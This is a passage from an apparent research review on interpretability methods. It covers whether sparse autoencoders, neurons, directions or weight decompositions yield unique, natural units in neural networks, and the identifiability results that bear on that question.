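The result also depends on how one measures complexity. The map in the proof is large when written as a table. With 16 inputs and one swapped coordinate, it needs an entry for each of 16 · 15 = 240 mixed codes, and with 1,000 inputs it needs 999,000 entries. But a short program could generate the table by running the algorithm on the two inputs involved in each code and searching for an unused activation that leads to the right answer. A penalty on the number of layers or parameters would exclude this map, but a penalty on the length of the shortest program might barely affect it.

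### Generalization and prediction

A map that only stores the answers to known swaps should fail on new ones. The theorem doesn't guarantee success on new swaps, and Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. Their main test on language models used new sentences, but the names in them had also appeared in the map's training data. When they used new names as well, they could no longer align the untrained 410-million-parameter model with the algorithm. This resolves the strangest result, that an untrained model seems to contain the algorithm. On the trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear one fairly good.

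Geiger and colleagues base their own answer on generalization. They think almost any map is good enough for an implementation, but an explanation should also help us predict what a system will do with unfamiliar inputs or after further training. They cite Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to locate variables in language models and then predicted how well the models would do on altered versions of a task. For example, a task that asks whether a price lies between two numbers might be altered to give the price in Turkish lira instead of dollars. Such a prediction can turn out wrong, which makes it a better test than more swaps on familiar inputs.

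They also emphasize how hard it was for Sutter and colleagues to learn the gerrymandered maps. The maps were hard to learn for the algorithm that stayed near 50%, but training found near-perfect maps for the others, including some for untrained language models.

Researchers who require generalization still have to choose how new the inputs must be. The untrained model passed the test with new sentences but failed it with new names. Requiring generalization may also fail to distinguish between two algorithms in a network that has learned the task. In the networks trained to run a known algorithm, non-linear maps scored almost equally well for the right and wrong algorithms on inputs that weren't used to train the maps. Those inputs were of the same kind as the training inputs, so a harder test might still tell the algorithms apart. The appropriate test depends on what someone wants to predict,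 and Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions on maps to differ between tasks and between brains and artificial networks.

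## Do sparse autoencoders recover a unique set of features?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs only a network's activations, so nobody has to guess in advance what the network represents. Distributed alignment search, by contrast, starts with an algorithm and looks for its variables in the network. Many researchers hoped that an SAE with a large enough dictionary would find the features the network uses, and eventually list them all. Paulo and Belrose (2025) mention in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that such a list could be used to check that a model will never lie.

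Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (its members have no smaller parts). The unit that an SAE learns is a latent, meaning one entry of its code together with the matching direction. If latents were canonical units, changing the random numbers from which training starts, or enlarging a dictionary that is already large enough, should make little difference to which latents the SAE learns.

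### Larger dictionaries

In an early study, a small SAE had a single latent for base64, a way of representing computer data as letters and digits. A larger SAE had three latents instead, one for the letters in such text, one for the digits, and one for passages that encode ordinary characters. Researchers call this feature splitting. Larger SAEs also had latents that smaller ones seemed to lack altogether, such as ones for particular chemical elements.

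Leask and colleagues developed a method called stitching to tell these two cases apart. It adds a latent from a large SAE to a small one, which is possible because an SAE's output is a sum over its active latents. The latent is new if adding it lowers the small SAE's reconstruction error, and it duplicates something already there if the error rises. Suppose an activation contains some feature at strength 1, and the added latent contributes 0.9 of it. If the small SAE has no latent for the feature, the error shrinks from 1 to 0.1. If the small SAE already reproduces the feature at 0.9, the total becomes 1.8 and the error grows from 0.1 to 0.8.

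They applied this to SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they instead counted a latent as new if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller SAE. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary were new. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". On text where this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.59, about twice as much as the larger one's. The smaller dictionary had missed something that the larger one captured, and the same was true at each of the next three doublings in size.

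Some of the larger SAE's latents that were not new resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, as if features had merged instead of splitting. A sparsity penalty encourages this mixing. Leask and colleagues give the example of coloured shapes. Six latents are enough to represent three colours and three shapes, but if an SAE has nine, one for each combination, a blue square activates one latent instead of two.

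To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions of a large GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE reconstructed each direction from about four of its own 2,304 directions. It split the latent for Albert Einstein into components for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A language model that saw only the descriptions of the components picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The components also resembled the latents of a small SAE trained directly on GPT-2's activations.

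This is good evidence that large dictionaries contain combinations, but the meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. The pieces listed for the Einstein latent would also describe Max Planck fairly well, so part of what makes the latent specific to Einstein may lie in the remaining 45%. There is also no more reason to call the pieces atomic than the original latents, because the researchers chose how many pieces the meta-SAE would learn (2,304).

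### Coarse and fine dictionaries

Feature splitting alone does not create a conflict between dictionaries. A latent for base64 and three latents for its parts describe the same thing at different levels of detail. The two dictionaries for coloured shapes are also easy to translate into each other, because "blue" is active exactly when one of the three latents for blue shapes is active.

The two dictionaries make different predictions about new cases. If blue triangles never occurred in the training data, the dictionary of combinations has no latent for them, but the dictionary of colours and shapes can still describe them. The dictionaries also conflict over what the network's later layers use. Those layers may read colour and shape separately, or they may respond specifically to blue squares, and an SAE's bias towards short codes is not evidence for either possibility.

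The comparison with maps fails altogether in cases of feature absorption. A dictionary may contain a latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The "lion" latent can come to represent the initial L as well, so that the general latent does not activate on "lion". The general latent then represents words that start with L, with some exceptions, which is not a coarser description of anything.

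Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose the size of a dictionary to suit the task. They leave open whether canonical units exist.

### Different seeds

If sparse autoencoders (SAEs) recover a unique set of features, two SAEs of the same size trained on the same data should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed. Since latents have no fixed order, an algorithm paired them to maximize average similarity. A latent counted as shared if both the direction it reads and the direction it writes had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. This threshold is strict, since in a space of 768 dimensions the best match among 32,768 random directions would reach only about 0.15.

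The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For an SAE with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the shared portion was 30%. Training more SAEs increased the share of latents with counterparts only slowly. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight.

Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the most similar latent in the other SAE responded to fragments inside longer words. A single training run therefore misses features that another run would find.

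*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had earlier reported that its SAEs were robust to the seed. Paulo and Belrose attribute the difference from their own results partly to dictionary size, because overlap falls as dictionaries grow, and partly to the type of SAE. Most of theirs were TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest entries in the code and set the rest to zero. SAEs with the older sparsity penalty overlapped more. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the latents as a useful way to divide up activation space. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to present the latents as one valid approximate decomposition and to report how many recur across seeds.

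### Readable latents from random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a latent with a clear meaning must correspond to something in the network, even if other runs miss it. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights and 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model wrote a description of each latent from texts that activated it, then used the description to judge whether marked words in other texts activate the latent.

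In the larger models, the scores for random and trained networks were similar. They fell to near chance only in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared. The readable latents in random networks therefore probably come from the fixed vector that each word has even without training, which is also why probes succeed on those networks.

The latents themselves did differ. In trained networks, later layers had more latents that responded to many different words, as one would expect of abstract features, whereas in random networks latents responded to only one or a few words in every layer. Heap and colleagues' result is about the scores, which can be as high for a latent that responds to "the" as for one that responds to irony. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing in trained networks.

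Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the SAE instead of the network. They began with artificial data that had 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. The SAEs had exactly the right number of latents and the right sparsity. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A variant that fixes the number of active latents per batch instead of per input recovered 3 of the 3,200, while explaining about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, the TopK SAE recovered 43% and three other types recovered 7–9%, although all four explained 71% of the variance.

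They also trained SAEs on real activations, from Gemma 2 2B, and forced the output directions to stay close to their random starting values. These SAEs scored about as well as ordinary ones on how readable their latents were (0.87 against 0.90), on predicting properties of a text from one latent (0.69 against 0.72), and on editing facts such as the country a city is in (0.73 against 0.72).

However, the constraint that kept directions "close" to their starting points was loose. It required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. A direction that starts out perpendicular to a feature can therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 to it, which leaves plenty of room for learning. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the score for editing facts dropped to around 0.6 and the explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58, although predictions of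 text properties hardly got worse. The fully frozen version is the fairer baseline, and ordinary SAEs beat it on some tests. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs as such.

### Can SAEs be made to agree?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, think the pessimism about seeds is premature. They argue that researchers should measure consistency routinely and choose SAEs that achieve it. Their measure pairs off the latents of two SAEs and averages the similarity:

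consistency = (1/m) Σ<sub>i</sub> |cos(d<sub>i</sub>, d′<sub>i</sub>)|

Here *m* is the number of latents, d<sub>i</sub> is a direction in one SAE, d′<sub>i</sub> is its partner in the other, and the pairing maximizes the average. On Pythia 160M, TopK SAEs reached 0.80. Paired latents with closer directions also tended to have more similar meanings. A language model rated the similarity of their descriptions at 8.3 out of 10 when the directions were close and 1.7 when they were nearly perpendicular.

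The average similarity could be 0.80 even if a quarter of the latents had no real partner, for example if three quarters of the pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest had 0.35. Song and colleagues also picked the training settings that gave the highest consistency, as they recommend doing, so 0.80 is a figure for well-tuned SAEs.

Their artificial data help explain why runs disagree. With 16 features and 16 latents, the directions that TopK SAEs learned had an average similarity of 0.97 to the true ones, compared with 0.63 for SAEs with the ordinary penalty. With 80 features and 160 latents, the match to the truth was still 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77, because the SAEs had several good latents for the same feature and the pairing did not choose among them consistently. With 800 features and only 80 latents, the match to the truth fell to 0.75 and the match between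 runs to 0.60. High consistency thus depends on having about the right number of latents, and nobody knows that number for a language model. Consistency also varies with how common a latent is. In Pythia, the average similarity was 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most common.

The studies disagree about which SAEs are most consistent. Song and colleagues rank TopK above the ordinary penalty, but Paulo and Belrose found the reverse, as did *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026). In the latter's comparison on GPT-2, 81% of latents in an SAE with the ordinary penalty recurred in nearly every run, against 52% for TopK at similar sparsity, though TopK explained more of the variance (89% against 83%). Part of the conflict may come from the measures, since Song and colleagues average similarities and the other two studies count latents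 above a threshold. In Song and colleagues' experiment, the SAE with the ordinary penalty also had many rarely active latents, which lowered its average. It is hard to say which type to prefer until someone applies both measures to the same SAEs.

### Stable subspaces

Gerasimov and colleagues have the most detailed data on individual latents. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a close match. About 52% of the latents recurred in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at around 8%.

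Removing the stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The researchers chose that ratio because unstable latents are active less often. Unstable latents mostly responded to pieces of words, capital letters and punctuation. Stability also distinguished the trained GPT-2 from one with random weights, which readability had not. When the researchers repeated the procedure on the random model, most of the stable latents disappeared, even though many descriptions still scored well.

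Gerasimov and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize the unstable latents in one SAE by their directions, and it worked almost as well on the other SAEs. The unstable latents are therefore more than noise, since those from different runs lie in the same region of activation space, though each run divides that region up differently.

They reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions. Of 100 features, 80 had separate directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. A latent for the other 20 had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run, although the runs agreed on roughly where the plane was. The latents varied because the same point in a plane can be built from different directions. For example, (1, 1) is the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1), but it is also a single step in the diagonal direction, and 20 directions allow many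 such alternatives.

The researchers had put the 20 features there themselves, so an SAE's failure to converge on particular directions doesn't prove that a network has none. In GPT-2, the shared region is much larger than a plane. By one measure of effective dimension, it takes up about 60% of the space. A random subspace of that size would also capture about 60% of the variance of evenly spread vectors, so the classifier is better evidence that the region is the same from run to run.

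In other cases there may be nothing more specific to find. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, point out that many concepts vary continuously. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, colours lie on a curved surface arranged by hue and lightness. An SAE can cover a circle of hues with six latents, each active on one stretch. A second SAE could cover it with six latents that are each shifted by half a stretch. The two SAEs would share no latents but would describe the same circle equally well.

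Bhalla and colleagues therefore want to treat such shapes as the basic units, and recover them from an SAE by grouping latents that tend to be active together or to exclude each other. They found that in practice SAEs mix the two strategies, with some latents covering a small stretch of the shape and others a large part of it. Their account fits colours and temperatures better than it fits the unstable latents in GPT-2, because capital letters and pieces of words do not obviously vary along a continuum.

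### The geometry an SAE assumes

Shapes and subspaces, like single latents, depend on the SAE that produced them. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show in *Projecting Assumptions* that every type of SAE can detect only concepts arranged in a certain way. Each latent in a ReLU SAE is active on one side of a flat boundary, so if three concepts sit at −5, 1 and 5 along a line, a latent can pick out either end but never the middle one alone. In a two-dimensional test, the best ReLU latents scored at most 0.5 out of 1 for detecting a concept that no flat boundary could separate, and 1 for a concept that a flat boundary could separate.

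TopK SAEs have a different limitation. They use the same number of latents for every input, which suits concepts of equal dimension. Hindupur and colleagues created five clusters of points, ranging from 6 to 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE reconstructed a cluster well only if its fixed number of latents exceeded the cluster's dimension, so a number that suited the low-dimensional clusters failed on the high-dimensional ones.

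They then designed an SAE, called SpaDE, in which each latent responds to the input's distance from a stored point and the number of active latents can vary. It detected both concepts in the two-dimensional test perfectly. But its design assumes that distance separates concepts, and in the same test it split one of the clusters in two. Training more SAEs of one type with different seeds cannot expose such an assumption, because every run shares it. A latent that recurs in SAEs of several types is better evidence of structure in the network than one that recurs only across seeds.

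## Are neurons, directions or weights the natural units?

An SAE's latents depend on assumptions that researchers build into it. Neurons and weights are part of the network before anyone interprets it, so several researchers have returned to them in search of less arbitrary units.

A unit would be natural if the network computes with it, so that later steps respond to it and it doesn't just reflect our choice of coordinates. It should also recur when the network is retrained from different random weights. And it should allow a short description of the network at a given level of accuracy, counting both the number of units involved and the words needed to describe each. A unit can meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, the transformer that learned addition modulo 113 computes with a wave of frequency 14, but another training run may settle on other frequencies.

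### The cat and the car

Neurons do well on the first standard because the nonlinearity in an MLP layer leaves little freedom except to reorder and rescale them. Researchers moved away from them because so many seemed polysemantic. Superposition offered an explanation, in which a network with too few neurons for its features uses the same neurons to represent unrelated ones. Cammarata, who helped find the classic examples of polysemantic neurons as a co-author of *Zoom In*, now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and his colleagues misread them.

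The most famous example is the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. According to Leiphone's *推翻一切！* (2026), a Chinese press account of the essay, fox faces, flames and the spray of a fireboat also activate the neuron, while balls and wheels reduce its activation. The older tools generated an image to activate the neuron as strongly as possible. The training photographs contained so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appeared in these images whether or not they were needed to activate the neuron.

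Another classic example was a circuit in which a car detector seemed to store its signal in a set of dog neurons, for later neurons to read out. Cammarata reports that nothing reads that combination of neurons, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind. Leiphone adds that the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object, such as a dog or a car, squarely faces the camera.

The last layer of InceptionV1 had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata blames weak tools and flaws in the architecture. When he retrained the network with later architectural improvements, at the same size and on the same data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had broader neurons, such as one for cars where a large network had several for different kinds of car. In the most extreme test that Leiphone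 describes, he cut a layer from 480 neurons to 10. One of the ten responded to curves and rings in general, replacing ten detectors for separate orientations.

These experiments are good evidence that image classifiers with too few neurons don't simply pack features together at random. They are compatible with the toy networks that stored five features as a pentagon. Those features occurred independently, so the networks had no broader concept to merge them into, whereas curves at different angles have an obvious one, curves in general.

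### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Neurons in many current language models have two inputs instead of one:

a = SiLU(w<sub>gate</sub> · x) · (w<sub>up</sub> · x)

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, so the first factor works roughly like a gate. The second factor can have either sign, which means that a neuron can have a strongly positive or a strongly negative activation. Cammarata calls these its two poles and interprets them separately. (Which pole is positive is arbitrary, because reversing both w<sub>up</sub> and the vector that the neuron writes leaves the network's function unchanged.)

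In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with smaller related ones. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops by branching out from what it already detects to related things. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that it combined two unrelated things.

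Leiphone illustrates this explanation with a neuron that begins with rapeseed flowers and reaches broccoli by way of yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields. A chain of associations can connect almost anything, so one that someone thinks up afterwards is weak evidence. Watching the offshoots appear during training is much better evidence, and Cammarata says the pattern held up everywhere he looked. A useful check would be to measure how often an interpreter finds an equally plausible chain for an imaginary neuron that responds to randomly chosen texts.

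He also acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how weak an activation has to be before one ignores it, and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also activates, more weakly, for MAGA hats and people connected with him. A neuron for the *Titanic* that seemed to have unrelated functions was often predicting the word "boat", which the tool missed because it used only the preceding text. In small samples restricted to strong activations, he puts the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures nearer 97%. He included a single score mainly because early readers felt lost without one.

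### Testing the descriptions

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire tested the idea more systematically in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP layers consists of many small networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. They said the evidence would have counted against neurons if single neurons rarely had an identifiable role, if no short description covered the inputs that drive a neuron to extreme values, or if descriptions were too vague to predict when the neuron would fire.

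Removing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. To find out what the strong activations do, Tigges and colleagues traced which components drive each neuron and which use its output, then grouped the cases into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. The team still describes some neurons as genuinely polysemantic.

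AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron. Using the description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since a description that mentions ships would pass even if the neuron responds only to ships that sink. Simulating the neuron token by token is harder. In the range of strong activations, simulated values repaired 73% as much of the damage from removing the neuron as the best possible simulation could have. The agents also used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. I find this the most persuasive test, since a vague description would be little help in beating so many natural examples.

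Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is John the evangelist. The neuron looks polysemantic judging by the texts that activate it, but its output looks simple. In their samples, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of cases. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network.

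### How many neurons per token

An explanation can be long even if every neuron in it is readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models have to keep on each token if loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. In four families of models without mixture-of-experts layers, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them.

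| Family | Parameters | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. A person can't read an account of one token that lists 286,000 neurons, however clear each entry is.

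inneratom-ai also questions the figure for Goodfire's model. Tigges and colleagues left one expert untouched because it processes every token. If one counts its neurons too, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%, or 12% with a better way of ranking them. Expert neurons may also look selective partly because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective, though nobody has yet repeated this check on the model that Goodfire used.

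These counts apply to the model's predictions in general, and a single behaviour may need far fewer neurons. inneratom-ai credits the research group Transluce with showing in November 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be both sparse and faithful. This result supports treating neurons as units, although inneratom-ai cites it in an essay against Cammarata's slogan.

Other researchers doubted that the essay changes much. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes the coverage in MIT Technology Review, where Chris Potts of Stanford described the essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internals. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. Cammarata acknowledged that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter, and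 that some readers had taken his claims too far.

The choice of texts is another concern. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that people want interpretability largely to anticipate what models will do in unfamiliar situations. A description that works on ordinary web text may fail there. Shone and Dunlap mention work from 2021 in which explanations of neurons changed with the dataset, and a sample of ordinary text is likely to miss a neuron's rare modes.

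### What directions add

Neurons can't be the units of the residual stream, because the stream has none. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the stream but not in the neurons. One reason is that superposition in every part of the network would cause too much noise from interference. Another is that the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. A small transformer with four layers might have 3,072 neurons per layer, or 12,288 in total, but only 768 dimensions in the stream to carry their outputs.

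Directions can also describe how features relate to each other. The days of the week, for example, lie on a circle in a plane, where a rotation can turn each day into the next, as Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms* explains. We could not learn this from a list of seven neurons, one for each day. In another Cognitive Revolution interview, *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer Dan Balsam describes a subspace in a vision model whose activations shift as a wolf walks, so that the model seems to track the animal, its parts and its position together.

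Directions trained on labelled examples still have an advantage for detection. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by their descriptions and outputs and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than trained classifiers. They worked about as well as trained vectors for steering.

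### Splitting the weights

Neurons and directions both describe activations. Parameter decomposition, which researchers began at Apollo Research and continued at Goodfire, splits the weights into parts instead. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), the parts have to add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be necessary on any given input, and each should be as simple as possible.

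The simplest kind of part is a matrix of rank one, which reads the input along a single direction *v* and writes to a single direction *u*:

W = u<sub>1</sub>v<sub>1</sub><sup>T</sup> + u<sub>2</sub>v<sub>2</sub><sup>T</sup> + … + u<sub>C</sub>v<sub>C</sub><sup>T</sup>

Many sets of parts add up to the same matrix. Take a 2 × 2 matrix that copies its input. We can split it into a part that copies the first coordinate and a part that copies the second. We can equally split it into parts that read and write along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1). On the input (1, 0), the diagonal parts give

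(½, ½) + (½, −½) = (1, 0)

so both are necessary, while the first split needs only one part. If the inputs are always (1, 0) or (0, 1), the requirement to use few parts favours the coordinates. If the inputs are always (1, 1) or (1, −1), it favours the diagonals. The weights alone don't determine the answer, and the choice of dataset matters here as it does for neurons.

To decide which parts an input needs, the method estimates a causal importance for every part. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) writes the output at token *t* as

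ŷ<sub>t</sub> = Σ<sub>c</sub> g<sub>t,c</sub> (v<sub>c</sub> · x<sub>t</sub>) u<sub>c</sub>

where g<sub>t,c</sub> is zero if part *c* plays no role there. A full description of a part therefore has to include when it is active, as well as what it reads and writes.

Two parts may seem unnecessary because they cancel each other out. If one adds 5 and the other subtracts 5, deleting both changes nothing, but deleting either one alone does. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* shrinks the supposedly unimportant parts by random amounts during training, which can expose such pairs. A later version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), searches for the combination of reductions that does the most damage. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports that this search was important for identifying which parts contribute to an output, and suggests that this casts some doubt on the subnetworks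 that other methods find.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method could use up to 38,912 parts across the model's 24 weight matrices but used only about 10,000. On average, 205 of these were necessary at each token position. The parts cover the attention layers, which have been hard to explain with SAEs and transcoders. The paper also used the parts as nodes in attribution graphs.

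These 205 parts are not directly comparable with the 14,000 neurons that the smallest Gemma 3 needs, because Gemma has four times as many parameters, the tests of accuracy differ, and the 205 parts come with a separate rule for when each is active. A fair comparison would apply the same limit on the loss to both kinds of unit in the same model.

The MLP layers have fewer active parts than neurons, which Linsefors cites as a reason to doubt that the neurons are in superposition. That seems right, but it doesn't make the neuron the natural unit. The weights leading into a single neuron form a matrix of rank one, so the method could have returned each neuron as a separate part. Since there are fewer parts than neurons, either some neurons hardly matter or some parts involve several neurons.

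The unused capacity is encouraging, because SAEs tend to split features further when they have more capacity. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) reports a similar result for a related method, tested on a tiny network that squares five numbers. With three subnetworks, the method covered three of the five inputs. With 10 or 15, the error fell, each subnetwork in use still handled a single input, and a few remained unused. But with five subnetworks the reconstruction error was 32%, so even this network didn't divide neatly into one simple part per input.

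The method also has trouble with mechanisms that are always active, because it separates mechanisms by which inputs need them. In the discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one commenter concedes that many circuits in the same layer would be hard to tell apart if they were all active at every position of every prompt.

Balsam doesn't expect a single unit to suit every part of a model. He would use subspaces for the residual stream, something close to neurons for MLP layers, and parameter decomposition for attention. This division follows the architecture, since MLP layers have a privileged basis and the residual stream doesn't.

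### Do separate networks find the same units?

Some units recur across models. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in several image classifiers, and Engels and colleagues found the circle of weekdays in language models from different developers. Single neurons in language models recur much less often. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared small models that differed only in their random starting weights, and found that just 1–5% of neurons had counterparts that consistently activated on the same inputs. These neurons usually had a clear meaning.

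Comparing networks neuron by neuron may understate how much they agree. If one network has a neuron for cars and another has three for kinds of car, the neurons may not match closely, even though both networks distinguish cars from everything else. Cammarata's image classifiers differed in roughly this way. They were readable at every size, but the larger ones had finer concepts, so they could not all have had the same set of neurons. They may still share the order in which broad concepts divide into narrower ones.

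Neurons seem more stable when training continues from an existing model. Shone and Dunlap found that finetuning reuses the functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, and they could locate a newly trained behaviour by comparing each neuron with its earlier version. But because both versions come from the same starting point, this is weak evidence of what a fresh training run would produce.

The weight-decomposition results from the 67-million-parameter model concern a single network. A useful next experiment would be to train that model twice from different random weights, decompose both copies, and check whether the parts that read and write similar things also become active on the same texts. Decomposing one copy twice would be a necessary control, since even two SAEs trained on the same network differ in many of their latents.

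## Which assumptions would make an answer unique, and can it be computed?

Units that recur across networks could still be one choice among several that fit equally well. Statisticians address this problem by stating assumptions about how the data arose, then trying to prove that only one set of hidden factors, or one class of equivalent sets, could have produced it. Such proofs now exist for some features of language models. For circuits, even a well-defined answer may take too long to compute.

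### Height, weight and percentiles

Suppose we have the heights and weights of many children and want to describe them with two independent factors. One can be height, and the other can be each child's weight percentile among children of the same height. At every height, a tenth of the children are in the bottom tenth, so the percentile contains no information about height. But we could also start with weight and use the height percentile, or start with some mixture of the two. Each choice gives two independent factors that reproduce the data exactly.

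This construction goes back to Darmois in 1952, and Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalized it slightly in 1999. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* explains that, because of this construction, independence alone cannot identify hidden factors if the mixing function can be any smooth, invertible function. Locatello and colleagues proved a version for machine learning in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). With two or more independent factors, infinitely many models generate the same data from differently mixed factors, so a method that uses only the data must be wrong about at least one of these models. The theorem covers arbitrary data, but *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that real data may have structure that favours the right factors.

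If the mixing is linear, whether the answer is unique depends on how the factors are distributed. Two independent Gaussian factors with equal variance form a round cloud of points, which looks the same after any rotation. Two independent factors spread evenly between −1 and 1 fill a square. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the new coordinates depend on each other, because a point at the far end of one new axis must be at zero on the other. Only the original axes give independent factors, though their order, sign and scale remain undetermined.

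For nonlinear mixing, extra information can restore uniqueness. If the factors are distributed differently in several countries, the true factors have to be independent in all of them, whereas a percentile constructed to be independent in one country usually won't be in another. One such proof requires more countries than the data has dimensions. Time series help in a similar way, because the factors have to be independent at every time lag. Other proofs rely on interventions that change the factors, or on pairs of examples in which only a few factors differ.

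### A theorem for pairs of texts

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, used pairs to get a uniqueness theorem for language models. One of their examples pairs a pretty pink round matte frame with an ugly grey round metallic one. Three of the five concepts differ, and nobody has to label which. If *c* lists the concepts behind a text and the activation is *z* = *Ac*, the difference between two activations is

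δz = A δc

A sparse shift autoencoder is an SAE trained on these differences, with a linear encoder and decoder. The theorem has five conditions:

- Activations are a linear function of the concepts.
- The concepts that vary within pairs have linearly independent directions, so there can't be more of them than dimensions.
- Their changes span every direction in the space of these concepts.
- For each varying concept, the pairs that leave it unchanged include, between them, changes in all the others.
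- The sizes of the changes have a continuous distribution.

The autoencoder must also have exactly one latent per varying concept, and the average number of active latents must not exceed the average number of concepts that change. Under these conditions, the autoencoder with the lowest error recovers the changes up to order and scale. Without the limit on active latents, it recovers them only up to an invertible linear mixture, so the basis is as arbitrary as in an ordinary linear layer.

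A case with two concepts shows what the limit does. Suppose a third of the pairs change only the first concept, by *a*, a third change only the second, by *b*, and a third change both. The true description has on average 4/3 nonzero entries. Now replace the second entry with the second change minus the first:

(a, 0) → (a, −a), (0, b) → (0, b), (a, b) → (a, b − a)

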